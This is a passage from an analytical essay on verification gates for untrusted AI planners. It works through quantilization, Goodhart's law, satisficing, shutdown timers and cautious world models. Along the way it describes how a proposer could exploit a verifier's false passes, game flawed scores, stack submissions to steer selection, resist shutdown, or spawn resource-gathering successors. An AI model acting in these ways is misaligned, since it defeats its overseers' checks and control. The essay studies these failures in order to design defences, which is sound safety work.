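*NOVA* (2026) analyses a similar loop in systems that generate candidate discoveries, keep the ones a verifier accepts, and use those to generate more. False positives enter the retained set and distort later generation. Anchoring the generator to a fixed reference limits the distortion but doesn't remove the invalid items from the set. Near the frontier of discovery, where candidates are least familiar, keeping false positives down takes more and more verification effort.

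*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) draws a similar distinction for "helper" models that oversee a main system. The main system is more likely to exploit a helper if the helper's output is its training signal than if its goal is largely independent of that output. The original Safeguarded AI design was the riskier kind, because it called for training policies on the violations that the verifier found.

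### Sampling from the top tenth

The best-of-N figures suggest mild optimization as a remedy. In 2015 Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formalized this idea as the *quantilizer*. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that a quantilizer sorts the actions in a base distribution by expected score and picks one at random from the top few per cent. For the delivery company, a trusted program could collect 1,000 approved plans, rank them, and pick one of the best 100 at random.

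The proof that this limits the risk is short. Let D(a) be the probability of plan a under the base distribution, and let q be the fraction the quantilizer draws from, here 0.1. Restricting the draw to the top tenth makes each plan in it ten times as likely as before and every other plan impossible. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, writes this as

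Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q

The total over all false passes is at most f/q, which is 0.022%/0.1, or about 0.22%. The company reaches that figure only if every false pass scores in the top tenth. The bound holds whatever makes the false passes attractive, so the company can apply it without knowing what is wrong with the specification.

Taking the best of ten approved plans has nearly the same worst case, since 1 − (1 − f)¹⁰ is also about 0.22%. A quantilizer's risk, however, does not grow when the planner generates more candidates. In exchange, its plans score lower on average than the best candidate. If scores follow a bell curve, the average plan in the top tenth is about 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, whereas the best of 1,000 is about 3.2 above it. Taylor proved that the quantilizer gets the highest expected score of any strategy with the same limit on how much it can magnify the base distribution's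 hidden harms.

#### What the bound assumes

The bound multiplies the base distribution's existing risk, so that distribution must already be fairly safe. This is plausible if the distribution describes what people ordinarily do. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* uses the base distribution to mark the domain within which the score can be trusted, and gives human choices as the example. Safety is much less plausible if the distribution is the output of an untrusted planner, because random sampling limits how hard the company optimizes when it chooses among plans, but not how hard the planner optimized when it made them. If 5% of that planner's approved plans were false passes, the top-scoring tenth could be half false passes.

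Carey's version of the guarantee uses the average hidden loss under the base distribution, and it also assumes that effects the score omits can't make a plan much better than its score indicates. Without that assumption, large hidden benefits could cancel large hidden losses in the average, and the top tenth might contain only the plans with the losses. If hidden effects can be very large in both directions, which *When to use quantilization* suggests is the right assumption for a fully general autonomous task, then imitating the base distribution is the only strategy with any guarantee.

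A third difficulty is that risk accumulates with repetition. If the company draws from the top tenth every day for 1,000 days, and the worst case holds each time, the chance of at least one unsafe plan is about 89%, the same as for choosing the best of 10,000 plans once. MIRI reports Taylor's own finding that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

Carey tested quantilizers on three simple simulated tasks with flawed scores. In one, a pinball player could earn points indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers. Full optimizers exploited the flawed score in all three tasks and did worse than the quantilizers. One quantilizer clearly beat plain imitation of human players at making a one-legged robot hop, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in pinball, the only task where the theoretical guarantee applied. The experiments support the claim that mildness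 avoids gaming, but are less encouraging about how much useful performance it adds.

### The nearest unblocked strategy

The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that closing each gap in a gate as it appears, which a company might prefer to sampling by lot, tends to fail in a predictable way. *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an entry on the online reference site Arbital, describes an AI whose goal is human happiness. The AI starts planning to give people heroin, so its programmers add a penalty for that, and it turns to cocaine. When they penalize a list of drugs, it considers inventing a new one. When they penalize giving people drugs by force, it plans to pay humans to do it, and later plans an advertising campaign to make people want heroin.

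The search found the heroin plan without any malice, because the plan scored well, and similar plans share whatever made it score well. When the programmers block one plan, the next-best plan is often the most similar one that the block doesn't cover. Each repair then seems to work until the AI becomes capable enough to consider new options.

Arbital lists three preconditions. First, the system must search by consequences, or by some other criterion that promotes similar plans for similar reasons. Second, the domain must be so rich that people cannot be sure they have described all the relevant neighbours. They could be sure in noughts and crosses, where they can examine every square. Third, the system must lack an exact criterion of value for the domain. Chess is rich, but a chess program has an exact definition of winning, so its programmers don't have to keep patching its criteria for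 a good position.

A verifier changes this argument because a safety specification usually bans an *outcome*, whereas most of the patches in the heroin story ban a *means*. If the specification limits the probability that anyone becomes addicted, it blocks paying humans, inventing drugs and running advertisements all at once, provided that the world model includes those routes. Asked about hidden misalignment, davidad similarly wrote that formal verification is "qualitatively different from the usual game of debugging whack-a-mole", because it can rule out a kind of bad behaviour entirely, relative to the specification, whatever causes it.

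That answer is right about outcomes the specification names. The nearest unblocked strategy is then a plan that leads to a different bad outcome, or to a named one by a route the model omits. In the happiness example, the AI's last idea is to alter people's brains to produce their own opiates. Whether this counts as addiction depends on the wording of the definition.

Arbital recommends letting an AI choose only from a whitelist of conservative categories of strategies, rather than from everything that nobody has banned. A gate whose specification consists of forbidden outcomes is still a blacklist, even though nothing runs without approval, because it passes everything provably free of those outcomes. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* proposes a different remedy, in which the AI infers the general rule behind its patches. For example, a cleaning robot banned from breaking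 white, blue and red vases should conclude that it must not break any vase. This could help with drafting a specification, but the search would then work against the inferred rule, which would also be imperfect.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied on the Arbital page that he did not expect anyone sensible to build a system that maximizes a goal subject to ad hoc exclusions, because the approach "looks totally doomed". He and Yudkowsky differed mainly on whether advanced systems would maximize anything over a rich domain. A gate in front of a maximizer has the structure both of them distrusted, except that a proof enforces the exclusions.

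### Goodhart's law at a pass mark

The argument about neighbours explains where a search goes after a gate blocks it. Goodhart's law explains more fully why the plans it finds there tend to be bad. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms. Its basic model suits a gate well because it has a regulator who cares about a true goal G but can see only a measured value M, and who permits every state where M is at least some threshold c.

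*Regressional* Goodhart is the effect of noise. If M equals G plus a random error, a threshold on M selects partly for plans with a high G and partly for plans with an error in their favor. Suppose a plan's true safety margin and the error in measuring it both average zero and have the same spread. A plan that measures two standard deviations on the safe side then has an expected true margin of only one, and about an 8% chance of being on the unsafe side. Proposers make this worse when safety lowers their score, because they choose plans that barely pass. Manheim and Garrabrant consider the effect unavoidable for any inexact measure. But it is predictable, and *Embedded Agency* (2019) suggests that it is the easiest variant to beat because Bayesian reasoning can correct for it. In the example, the engineers could require a measured margin twice as large as the true margin they need.

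*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when selection moves into a region where the old relationship between M and G no longer holds. The company's map may be accurate for every street in current traffic. But a plan that sends sixty vans down one street will jam it, and if the model treats travel times as fixed, the verifier will not detect the problem. No amount of data about ordinary days would reveal the error. *Embedded Agency* describes this variant as especially frightening because behaviour can change sharply as a system becomes more powerful, often with little or no warning. A larger margin does not solve this, because nobody knows how large it would have to be.

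*Causal* Goodhart arises when an action changes the link between the measure and the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of windmills, which alter the wind that the builder measured when choosing the site. An action can also set the measure directly. If the specification limits the driving hours recorded in the vans' logs, a plan can satisfy it by having drivers switch off the logger on the way home.

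In *adversarial* Goodhart, someone with different aims exploits the measure. One of the paper's models shows how a regulator's own selection can produce the result an opponent wants. Suppose the company that supplies the planner also sells fuel. The planner favours long routes where the map understates driving times and short routes where it overstates them. Across all its plans, fuel sales don't rise. But the gate rejects plans that seem to exceed nine hours at the wheel, which tends to remove those with overstated times and leave a larger share of long routes. An auditor who looked at the planner's raw output would find no bias towards fuel sales, because the bias appears only after the gate rejects plans.

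Noise and extreme plans can cause trouble for any proposer that selects hard enough, even if it doesn't intend to deceive. The fuel supplier's trick requires a planner that has its own aim and knows roughly where the verifier errs. A gate for untrusted AI has to withstand both kinds of failure, and an error rate measured on ordinary plans is weak evidence about how it will handle either.

### When a gate does restrict the search

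All of these arguments apply only if there are false passes. If Pass \ S is empty, f is zero, and 1 − (1 − f)ᴺ is zero for every N, so even the most powerful search cannot get an unsafe action through the gate. This is an advantage over filters that always make some errors, and Scrivens (2026) quantifies it in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*.

Scrivens considers an AI system that repeatedly proposes changes to its own parameters. One kind of gate is a classifier, which judges each change by its features. If safe and unsafe changes overlap in those features, a classifier cannot approve useful changes without also approving some unsafe ones. Suppose the two groups lie one standard deviation apart, and the designers will tolerate one expected false acceptance in a million proposals. Even the best possible classifier would then approve only about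 87 useful changes on average. A sound verifier that recognizes half of the safe changes would approve about 500,000 and no unsafe ones.

Scrivens gives a simple example of such a verifier, which starts from parameters that people have already shown to be safe with a margin m. If a change of size d can alter the system's behaviour by at most L × d, then every change smaller than m/L is safe, and the verifier approves only those changes. Even a clever optimizer can't find an unsafe change in this region, because the proof covers every point in it.

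The guarantee covers only a listed set of operating scenarios. In a demonstration on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, Scrivens estimated L from samples instead of proving it, and "safe" meant only that the model's predictions of text did not become much worse. A companion paper, *Empirical Validation of the Classification-Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (2026), adds that when the system moves from one verified region to the next, its safety margin should shrink towards zero if the optimizer pushes towards the constraint's boundary. The plans are still safe according to the model, but a proposer that always ends up at the boundary leaves no margin for even a small error in L or in the list of scenarios.

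A false pass does harm only if the search selects it. In the last row of the table above, choosing the best of 10,000 plans is no riskier than choosing at random, because unsafe plans score no better than safe ones. If false passes usually score badly, a stronger search is safer than a weak one. Some evidence suggests that skill by itself does not produce false passes. Stroebl and colleagues found fewer of them from stronger models, and *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) reproduced the correlation on three sets of programming problems. But those models were mostly trying to solve the problem, so the finding may not apply to a strong model that tries to pass the tests by any means.

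The case for restriction is right if the specification and model leave no false passes within the proposer's reach, or if neither the score nor anything else leads the proposer to favor them. It is approximately right if the selection is weak compared with the gate's accuracy. With f at 0.022%, a company that accepts a 1% risk can take the best of 45 approved plans and stay within that limit, even in the worst case. The case for redirection is right if false passes remain, the search is strong enough to find them, and either they are over-represented among the highest scores or the proposer favors them for another reason. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that it is difficult to write a specification for an open-ended domain without leaving a substantial gap. Designers could still weaken the preference for false passes, for example with a specification that a plan can fully meet, so that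 further searching would not raise the score.

The other option is a stricter gate, but a stronger search requires a more accurate gate. To choose the best of a million approved plans at a worst-case risk of 1%, the company would need no more than one false pass per 100 million approved plans. To confirm that rate by sampling, with 95% confidence, it would have to examine about 300 million approved plans and find none unsafe. The examiners would also need a way to recognize unsafe plans that the specification had missed.

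Even a gate with no false passes would constrain only what goes through it. *Extinction Risks from AI* (Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson, 2024) presents, without endorsing or rejecting it, an argument that restrictions on a sufficiently powerful agent fail by default. The agent might act through people or organizations, build tools or copies of itself that the restriction doesn't cover, disrupt the mechanism that enforces it, or do something nobody foresaw. The paper also points out that many thought experiments place the rules outside the world in which the agent acts. A real gate consists of computers and people, and the proposer communicates with them every time it submits a plan.

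## Does a specification that can be fully met relieve the pressure?

If a proposer had nothing left to gain once its plan met the specification, a gate would weaken the search as well as filter its results, which would make gating a kind of mild optimization. Dalrymple and colleagues build this idea into their account of specifications, which rules out any that evaluate the state of the world on an unbounded scale. A footnote explains that a system should be able to satisfy its specification completely "in order to relieve optimisation pressure".

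### Scores with a ceiling

Suppose the delivery company scores a plan by the total number of parcels it will ever deliver. This score has no upper limit, so a stronger planner can always look for a plan that delivers more, perhaps by driving rival firms out of business. The company could instead use the probability that all of today's 400 parcels arrive by noon, which can't exceed 100%. But no plan in an uncertain world reaches 100%, so the planner can still look for a better one. It can get from 99% to 99.9% by hiring spare vans, and to 99.99% by persuading the police to close the roads.

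Dalrymple described this problem in 2023, observing that a system can always make a desired outcome more probable by gaining power. He proposed capping the score at a reasonable probability, such as 98%. A plan with a 98% chance of success then scores as well as one with a 99.99% chance, so the planner gains nothing by closing the roads. Ordinary plans must be able to reach the cap. This is consistent with the footnote, which describes a bounded scale as necessary but not sufficient for full satisfaction.

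A ceiling is also useful when the quantity it limits is a safety risk. A planner that must minimize the probability of any driver exceeding nine hours at the wheel will keep every van in the depot, but it can send the vans out as usual if it only has to keep that probability below one in a thousand. Goodhart's law applies to quantities that a search pushes to extremes, and once a plan meets the limit, the planner has no reason to reduce the probability further.

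### Deontic sufficiency and boundaries

Dalrymple's larger hope was that safety as a whole could have a maximum that can be reached. His 2022 post, written as davidad, proposes the *Deontic Sufficiency Hypothesis*, which says that there is a list of features, each with a maximum value of zero, such that a catastrophe is unlikely if all of them are close to zero. The hypothesis also says that existing science is enough to bring them all to zero with high probability, which the post calls "saturating" them.

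*Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* (Kolly and Segerie, 2023), an explainer that Dalrymple proofread, gives his analogy of a concert. If you know that the sound stays below 80 decibels, you can be confident that the concert won't damage your hearing, even if you don't understand music. The limit is easy to state, and a concert at 70 decibels meets it as fully as one at 40.

Dalrymple expected most of the features to measure violations of *boundaries*, a concept that the researchers Andrew Critch and Scott Garrabrant were trying to formalize. The formalization uses a *Markov blanket*, a set of variables that separates a thing's inside from its outside. If you know the state of the blanket, you can't learn anything more about the inside by observing the outside. A person's blanket is roughly the skin and the senses. Violence and pandemics break through it, so a specification based on boundaries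 would count them as harm. Cancer develops inside it, and treatment would cross the boundary, so Dalrymple accepted that such a system probably couldn't be used to cure cancer, as Kolly and Segerie report.

Speech is a harder case, because propaganda reaches people through their eyes and ears just as honest advice does. davidad relied on other provisions to deal with it. The score would penalize departures from the course the world would have taken without powerful AI, and the world model would contain very little information about how people respond to what they hear.

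How much pressure a ceiling of zero relieves depends on whose violations count. If only the AI system's own effects count, then a system that does nothing scores zero, and so do many modest plans. But Dalrymple also wanted a "night watchman", an AI system that guarantees everyone basic security and does nothing else. (Dalrymple traces the phrase to the philosopher Robert Nozick.) Its score would be zero only if nobody violated anyone's boundaries and everyone had a minimum of resources, and a system would need enormous power to achieve that. Dalrymple's post partly avoids the problem by counting only the system's own impact for an initial period, while it builds "planetary-scale infrastructure".

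### Limits on time

The third part of the case, the *time-bounded optimization thesis*, is that designers can train high-performing systems to optimize only for outcomes within a limited period, so that the systems have no reason to permanently lock in the world's course. The main device is a shutdown timer, which makes the reward strongly negative if the system is still running when the time runs out.

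The size of the penalty for running late limits how likely an optimal system is to do so. Let the total reward for the task lie between 0 and B, and let the penalty be C × B. Assume that some policy is certain to shut down on time, so it gets at least 0. A system that runs late with probability δ gets at most B − δCB on average. This is negative whenever δ is greater than 1/C, so an optimal system runs late with probability at most 1/C. If C is 1,000, that limit is one in a thousand.

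davidad explains that nothing after the deadline affects the reward, so the system has no motive to persuade people to extend it. The timer therefore removes the largest prize from the search, which is control of the long-term future.

Even a specification that can be fully met leaves smaller incentives to resist shutdown or gather resources. Dalrymple's example is a robot with ten minutes to fold laundry. If it could protect itself from being switched off by spending two of those minutes doing so, it would do this whenever it thought the chance of an early shutdown was above 20%. Other agents can also give the robot a reason to seek long-term resources. It might build a second AI system that lasts for years and gathers resources, and promise those resources to anyone who helps with the folding now. Dalrymple also conceded that any system with enough time and freedom of action to save the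 world would have enough to take control of it.

The proposed time limits ranged from a minute to decades. davidad's post suggested that a founding coalition might give the top-level policy "some number of decades". Four months later, Kolly and Segerie gave a week as an example for the top-level policy and a minute for the narrower systems under it. They reported that Dalrymple was optimistic about finding features that would ensure safety for a few weeks, and they warned that relying on those features for decades could be risky. They also listed other limits on the ideal system, such as working in one part of the environment and at one level of detail, and acting only when several policies agreed.

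### The strawberry theorem

The commenter under davidad's post who hoped that a gate would leave only milder policies put that case in its purest form. The comment takes up a well-known thought experiment in which an AI system must put two strawberries on a plate that are identical cell by cell, though not molecule by molecule, and do nothing else. The commenter's summary of Dalrymple's plan is to write a logical statement such that proving it solves the problem. In symbols, the statement about a policy π is:

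P( two such strawberries on the plate, and no other high-level effect | π, m ) ≥ p for every m in M

As before, M is the set of world models, and p is a "pretty-high" probability. People would build the models, and an untrusted system would search for a policy and a proof. The policy would make the strawberries and shut down.

The strawberry theorem covers the whole task, whereas the delivery company's specification covers only safety and the planner competes on a separate score. A proposer that has proved the theorem has finished, because a theorem is either proved or not. If every useful task could be specified this way, the proposer would have no score left to maximize.

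But a policy can satisfy the theorem's ceiling without being mild. A policy that seizes every laboratory on Earth to be extra sure of producing the strawberries also succeeds with probability above p. Only the words "no other high-level effect" exclude it, and only if every hidden side effect shows up in at least one of the models. The commenter said that much depends on making the models varied enough to expose a harmful policy, but not so hostile that every useful policy fails too.

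Besides the adversarial pressure on the theorem, the commenter's other concern was that finding such a policy may amount to building and aligning a general AI system. The commenter wanted a toy example small enough for people to see that the only policies satisfying the theorem do some new kind of optimization, neither "satisfaction" (accepting whatever is good enough) nor "meliorization" (roughly, continuing to improve on the current plan). This is a demanding test because every policy in the pass set would have to be mild. How someone picks among them would then hardly matter.

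The nearest thing to such an example in the published plans was a toy version of the video game Super Mario, with a set of probability distributions as its world model. Kolly and Segerie's explainer listed it among the early projects for 2023. About two years later, one of them noted that nobody had built the game and called the lack of prototypes "my number one concern". Another reader, who had studied the relevant mathematics for half a year, had no idea what the project could mean. A later comment pointed to an ARIA funding call for a gatekeeper in a video game. Even a working game would answer the commenter only if someone examined all the policies that pass, including those that nobody would choose to run.

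### The pressure that remains

A gated search can be under pressure both to improve its safety score and to perform better at its task. A specification that can be fully met removes only the first pressure. For example, a delivery planner that has met the limit on driving hours is still under pressure to deliver more parcels.

Dalrymple designs for performance as well as safety. In a 2024 thesis, Dalrymple calls for policies with safety guarantees for a limited period "while also achieving high performance" in typical situations. One goal of the programme was a controller that outperforms uncertified ones, because companies wouldn't otherwise adopt it.

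The 2022 architecture trains many policies, calculates how much each is worth to each group of stakeholders, and selects one that is *Pareto-optimal*, meaning no other policy is better for one group without being worse for another. This is compatible with mildness if every group has a level at which it is fully content. Suppose the delivery company's customers want their parcels by noon and the residents along its routes want no vans before seven. Any plan that achieves both is Pareto-optimal, so the search can stop at the first one it finds.

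But Kolly and Segerie expect the groups' wishes to conflict most of the time. If the vans can't reach everyone by noon without starting before seven, every plan leaves at least one group dissatisfied. The search then has to find the plans where any gain for the customers makes things worse for the residents, which requires making every improvement that harms nobody. Gaps in the specification are most likely to matter in extreme plans like these.

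The pressure can also return in the systems below the top-level policy. In the 2022 design, that policy writes reward functions for narrower systems that carry out individual tasks. Even if the top-level policy only has to reach 98%, it could give one of these systems an unbounded reward for a one-minute job, unless the specification also requires ceilings on those rewards.

### Using up the risk allowance

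A maximizer given a limit on risk may take any amount of risk up to that limit. Suppose that on Sundays the company runs a single van, and the only danger is that the driver spends more than nine hours at the wheel. The actual driving time follows a bell curve around the planned time, with a standard deviation of 20 minutes. The company's human dispatcher has always planned seven and a half hours. The margin of 90 minutes is 4.5 standard deviations, so the risk is about 3.4 in a million.

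The specification allows a risk of one in a thousand, which requires a margin of only 62 minutes. Every extra stop raises the planner's score, so the planner adds stops until the planned time is seven hours and 58 minutes. The company gains 28 minutes of deliveries, and the risk rises about 300-fold. Over 52 Sundays, the chance of at least one violation goes from about 0.02% to about 5%. The gate has worked as written, but if its designers meant one in a thousand as a limit that the van would rarely approach, the planner has turned it into the normal level of risk.

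The planner also has less protection against errors in the model. If the true standard deviation is 25 minutes, the dispatcher's plan has a risk of 0.00016, well within the limit, while the planner's has a risk of about 0.0067, nearly seven times the limit.

This happens whenever more risk brings a higher score, as it often does in business, where safety margins take time and money. It doesn't happen if the best plan is also a cautious one. Conservative proofs also give some protection, because the verifier checks a proved bound against the limit, and the real risk may be much lower than that bound. But davidad notes that tighter bounds take more computing time. A proposer with more computing power can therefore find a tighter proof for a riskier plan, giving up some of that safety margin for a higher score.

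The company could set the limit at the level of risk it wants to take, or subtract a penalty for risk from the score so that the planner adds a stop only if it is worth the danger. Both options require people to decide how much risk is worthwhile, not just how much is tolerable.

### Three ways to choose an approved plan

The company could also change how it picks a plan from the pass set. It could take the best plan, the first one that reaches a performance bar (*satisficing*), or one at random. The table applies these rules to the earlier example, in which 0.022% of approved plans are unsafe. It assumes that plans arrive in random order, that their scores roughly follow a bell curve and, as the worst case, that every unsafe plan outscores every safe one.

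| Rule | Average score, in standard deviations above a typical plan | Worst-case chance of an unsafe plan | Does a longer search raise the risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 1,000 | 3.2 | 20% | Yes |
| First to reach a bar that one plan in 1,000 reaches | 3.4 | 22% | No |
| First to reach a bar that one plan in ten reaches | 1.75 | 0.22% | No |
| Random | 0 | 0.022% | No |

Satisficing with a low threshold has the same worst-case risk as a quantilizer that draws from the top tenth of plans. With a very high threshold, it is about as risky as taking the best of 1,000 plans. We therefore know little about a satisficer's risk until we know its threshold. A fixed threshold still has an advantage over taking the best plan, because a more powerful search only reaches the threshold sooner, whereas the best plan becomes more extreme as the search grows.

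An untrusted proposer may not submit plans in random order. If it has an aim of its own, taking the first acceptable plan lets it choose which plan runs by submitting its favourite first. Under a random draw, it can submit 999 slight variations of its favourite alongside one honest plan. Taking the best plan forces its favourite to outscore the others submitted, though the proposer can hold back any plan that would beat it. The second and third rules are mild only if a trusted program generates the plans, or at least controls which plans enter the draw. davidad's post includes a publicly verifiable source of random numbers, but uses it to settle the bargain among stakeholders after the search for high-performing policies has finished.

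### Objections to satisficing

The best-known objection is that a satisficer can accept extreme plans. If the task is to succeed with a probability of 98%, building a second, maximizing AI system to do the job is acceptable, and it may be the easiest option for a very capable system. A gate partly addresses this objection. The company's own program checks plans against the threshold, so the proposer can't change the rule by modifying itself. The specification can also forbid plans that create new optimizers, though this is much harder to check for a plan to write software than for a list of van routes.

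A second difficulty is that thousands of plans may reach the maximum, so the system needs a tiebreaker, which can become a new target for optimisation. Dalrymple considered having the system use as little energy as possible once it had reached the maximum. For the delivery company, this might favour a plan in which drivers throw parcels from moving vans, because braking wastes fuel.

He pointed out a similar flaw in his penalty for departing from the expected course of events. A system can reduce the penalty by controlling things unrelated to its task so that they turn out as expected. He hoped that a world model with very cautious assumptions about human behaviour would make leaving people alone the better strategy. Another option is to calculate the score as if those unrelated things had gone as expected, whatever the system did to them. This removes the system's reason to control them,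 but also its reason to avoid disturbing them. A random draw among the tied plans creates no new target, so it is the safest tie-breaker if the plans come from a trustworthy source.

In established industries, past performance is a fairly good guide to where to set the bar. The company knows what its dispatchers achieve, and could accept the first approved plan that is 5% better. There is no comparable record for tasks that people have never done, such as designing a defence against hostile AI systems. The bar for those tasks would be a guess, and setting it too high would bring back the pressure.

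A company that satisfices may also lose business to one that keeps optimizing. Dalrymple's thesis demands high performance, but its strategy for persuading AI developers to cooperate only required that safeguarded systems deliver more than 5% of the economic value of unconstrained AI. A plan can also meet the thesis's goal of outperforming uncertified controllers, and the search could stop there. But the thesis has no such stopping rule, and it trains policies with reinforcement learning, which keeps raising the reward for as long as training continues.

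## Can cautious world models catch plans that exploit modelling errors?

A proof that a plan is safe in a world model shows that it is safe in the real world only if the model is accurate, or if its errors make the plan look more dangerous than it is. Andrew Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, cites the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a formal tool to show that bugs in the lander's software wouldn't make it fail, but the proof didn't cover the physical process of landing or a defective transistor in the computer. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes only about a fifth of the risk to software.

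A proposer behind a gate searches through thousands of plans, and that search can favour plans whose outcomes the world model mispredicts. The engineers' proof also left out some landing conditions, but nobody was searching for them.

### Why selected plans favour the model's errors

Suppose the delivery company's planner has 1,000 routes to choose from, and every one would really take 9 hours 15 minutes, when the limit is nine hours. The map's estimates are right on average, but each is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of ten minutes. Each route therefore has about a 7% chance of appearing to take less than nine hours, so about 67 of the 1,000 appear to meet the limit, and the shortest appears to take about 8 hours 43 minutes. A planner that favours shorter routes, to leave time for more parcels, will submit that one, with a correct proof that it meets the limit according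 to the map.

Decision analysts call this the *optimizer's curse*. The option that looks best usually looks better than it is, because choosing the best estimate favours options whose errors make them look good. Manheim and Garrabrant call this noise effect regressional Goodhart, and here it occurs within the world model. It happens even when the map is unbiased and the planner has no information about where the errors are, and it grows as the planner searches more options. Among a million such routes, the one that looks best would appear about 49 minutes shorter than it is.

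A safety margin can cover errors this small and regular. But world models also have large errors in a few places, such as the travel time of two minutes instead of fifteen for the old-town lane. No ordinary margin covers those, and a search will find them if they raise the score.

### The error bound under selection

Dalrymple and colleagues give the formula (1 − ε)ⁿ for model error, where ε is the chance of a modelling error at each of n steps. The formula looks reassuring for short plans. If ε is at most 0.001, the lower bound on safety is about 90% over 100 steps, but it falls to about 37% over 1,000.

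The proof covers every run in which the model is right throughout. The model is right at the first step with probability at least 0.999, and at each later step with probability at least 0.999 given that it was right at all earlier steps. Multiplying these probabilities gives a lower bound on the chance of a safe run. The true chance may be higher, since many modelling errors do no harm. But multiplying requires the 0.001 limit on error to hold whatever happened at earlier steps. If the engineers know only that each step taken by itself has a 0.001 chance of error, the bound weakens to 1 − nε, which is 90% over 100 steps but zero over 1,000.

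In the formula, ε is a property of the model, but the chance of meeting an error also depends on the plan. Suppose one street in a thousand on the company's map has a badly wrong travel time. A 100-street route chosen without regard to those errors avoids all of them about 90% of the time. Now suppose the wrong times are all too short, which raises a route's score, and the planner is 50 times as likely to use one of these streets as any other. Nearly 5% of the streets on its routes then have wrong times, even though the map is as accurate as before, and a 100-street route avoids all the errors less than 1% of the time.

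For a selected plan, ε has to be an upper limit for every plan the proposer might submit. Records of ordinary driving can't establish such a limit, because they contain few of the plans an optimizer would choose. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that using powerful AI is likely to create unprecedented situations and that designers should assume conditions will differ from their data, but their formula doesn't adjust for this.

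They offer a partial remedy when they discuss models based on physics: the specification can require the system to stay where the model is known to be accurate. The company could allow only streets with at least 50 recorded trips, at the usual hours and with the usual number of vans. The error rate from ordinary driving would then be a better guide, although the planner could still favour well-recorded streets where the model was wrong. The rule would also exclude most unfamiliar plans, which are much of the reason for using a powerful planner.

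### Levels of world model

How much there is to exploit depends on how people built the model. Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety each kind would provide if someone succeeded in building it:

| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None, so assumptions about the world stay implicit in the training data and the system's design |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator |
| 2 | A machine-learned generator of causal models, which people test by checking that it gives enough weight to models from science |
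| 3 | One or more probabilistic causal models, perhaps machine-generated, that human experts have fully audited |
| 4 | Models that someone has formally verified as sound abstractions of the laws of physics |
| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world |

A *sound abstraction* omits detail but has a counterpart for everything the real system can do, and it may also include behaviour that can't happen. A safety proof for the model therefore also holds for the system, and a search finds no omitted behaviour to exploit. A black-box simulator is much more vulnerable to this kind of exploitation, because many machine-learning methods are confidently wrong in novel situations and a strong search tends to reach them.

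Engineers already write adequate models by hand for aircraft controllers, where they know or control the surroundings. For an economy or an ecosystem, Dalrymple and colleagues expect to need AI systems that write the model as a program people can read. They think the main difficulty will be making such models predict accurately. A single system can also model its sensors very rigorously and the people it deals with less rigorously. Even perfect physics would leave some questions open, such as whether a molecule is toxic, which depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physical laws.

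### Requiring a plan to pass under every model

If no single model is trustworthy, the verifier can require a plan to pass under every model in a credal set, as it did for the battery. A *nondeterministic* model goes further by listing possible behaviours without probabilities, so the verifier must check each one. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using such models for human behaviour, because a model of people that was both accurate and intelligible would amount to a general AI system.

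Suppose the company is unsure how long a trip down the old-town lane takes. It takes two minutes in model A and fifteen in model B. The planner submits a route with 24 trips down the lane and five hours of other driving. The driver drives for 5 hours 48 minutes in model A and 11 hours in model B, so the gate rejects the plan.

It would refuse even if model B were very unlikely. If the engineers gave B a probability of 0.05% and averaged the two models, the plan's chance of breaking the limit would be 0.0005, half of what the specification allows, and the plan would pass. (Credal sets of the kind davidad uses also contain every blend of A and B. These don't affect the verdict, because a blend's probability of harm always lies between those of the two models.)

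Requiring agreement also weakens the optimizer's curse, because the planner can exploit an error only if every map contains it. In the earlier example of 1,000 routes that all take 9 hours 15 minutes, about 67 look legal on any one map. If the company has five maps whose errors are independent of each other, the chance that even one route looks legal on all five is about one in 750. If all five maps come from the same faulty survey, they share their errors, and about 67 routes still pass.

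#### What caution costs

If model A is right about the lane, the gate has rejected a safe plan. The company can use the lane at most 16 times a day on that route, however quick the lane really is. Requiring independent maps to agree can also reject legal routes. A route that actually takes 8 hours 50 minutes looks legal on one map 84% of the time, but on all five only 42% of the time.

The gate can even reject every plan it is given. Suppose roadworks will close either the bridge or the tunnel to the northern suburbs, with a three-hour queue at whichever one closes, and the company has a model for each case. Every fixed route north fails under one of the models, although one crossing will be open. A policy of having the driver check the traffic news before choosing a crossing passes under both. Checking plans against a credal set therefore favours those that gather information before committing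 to an action.

Engineers can recover some of the lost performance by keeping probabilities where they trust them. Suppose a route runs through 40 streets, each equally likely to take three minutes more or three minutes less than the map shows. If the verifier must allow for all 40 running late at once, the route needs a two-hour margin. If the delays are independent, the total delay exceeds about an hour only one day in a thousand, so a verifier that accepts that risk can halve the margin. But the planner can then exploit the assumption of independence by choosing streets that tend to run late together, such as those around a football ground.

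#### When no model contains the variable

A set of models can catch a problem that nobody thought of if the range of outcomes it allows includes that problem's effects. Suppose part of the company's area lies across a causeway that floods at high tide, and none of its models includes tides. If the models still allow a crossing to take anything from five minutes to two hours, the gate will refuse a full day's route with four crossings.

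Checking a plan against several models doesn't work if all of them leave out the affected quantity. Suppose every model assumes that each van has one driver all day, so none of them tracks who is driving. The planner proposes that some drivers finish one van's round and then take over another van. No van is on the road for more than nine hours, but one driver is at the wheel for twelve. The plan passes under every model, and it would pass under a thousand more that differed only in their travel times. It also delivers more parcels per driver, which makes the search more likely to find it.

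The models in the set must differ in what they represent, as well as in their numerical values, for each harmful plan to be exposed by at least one of them.

### A Bayesian bound on the probability of harm

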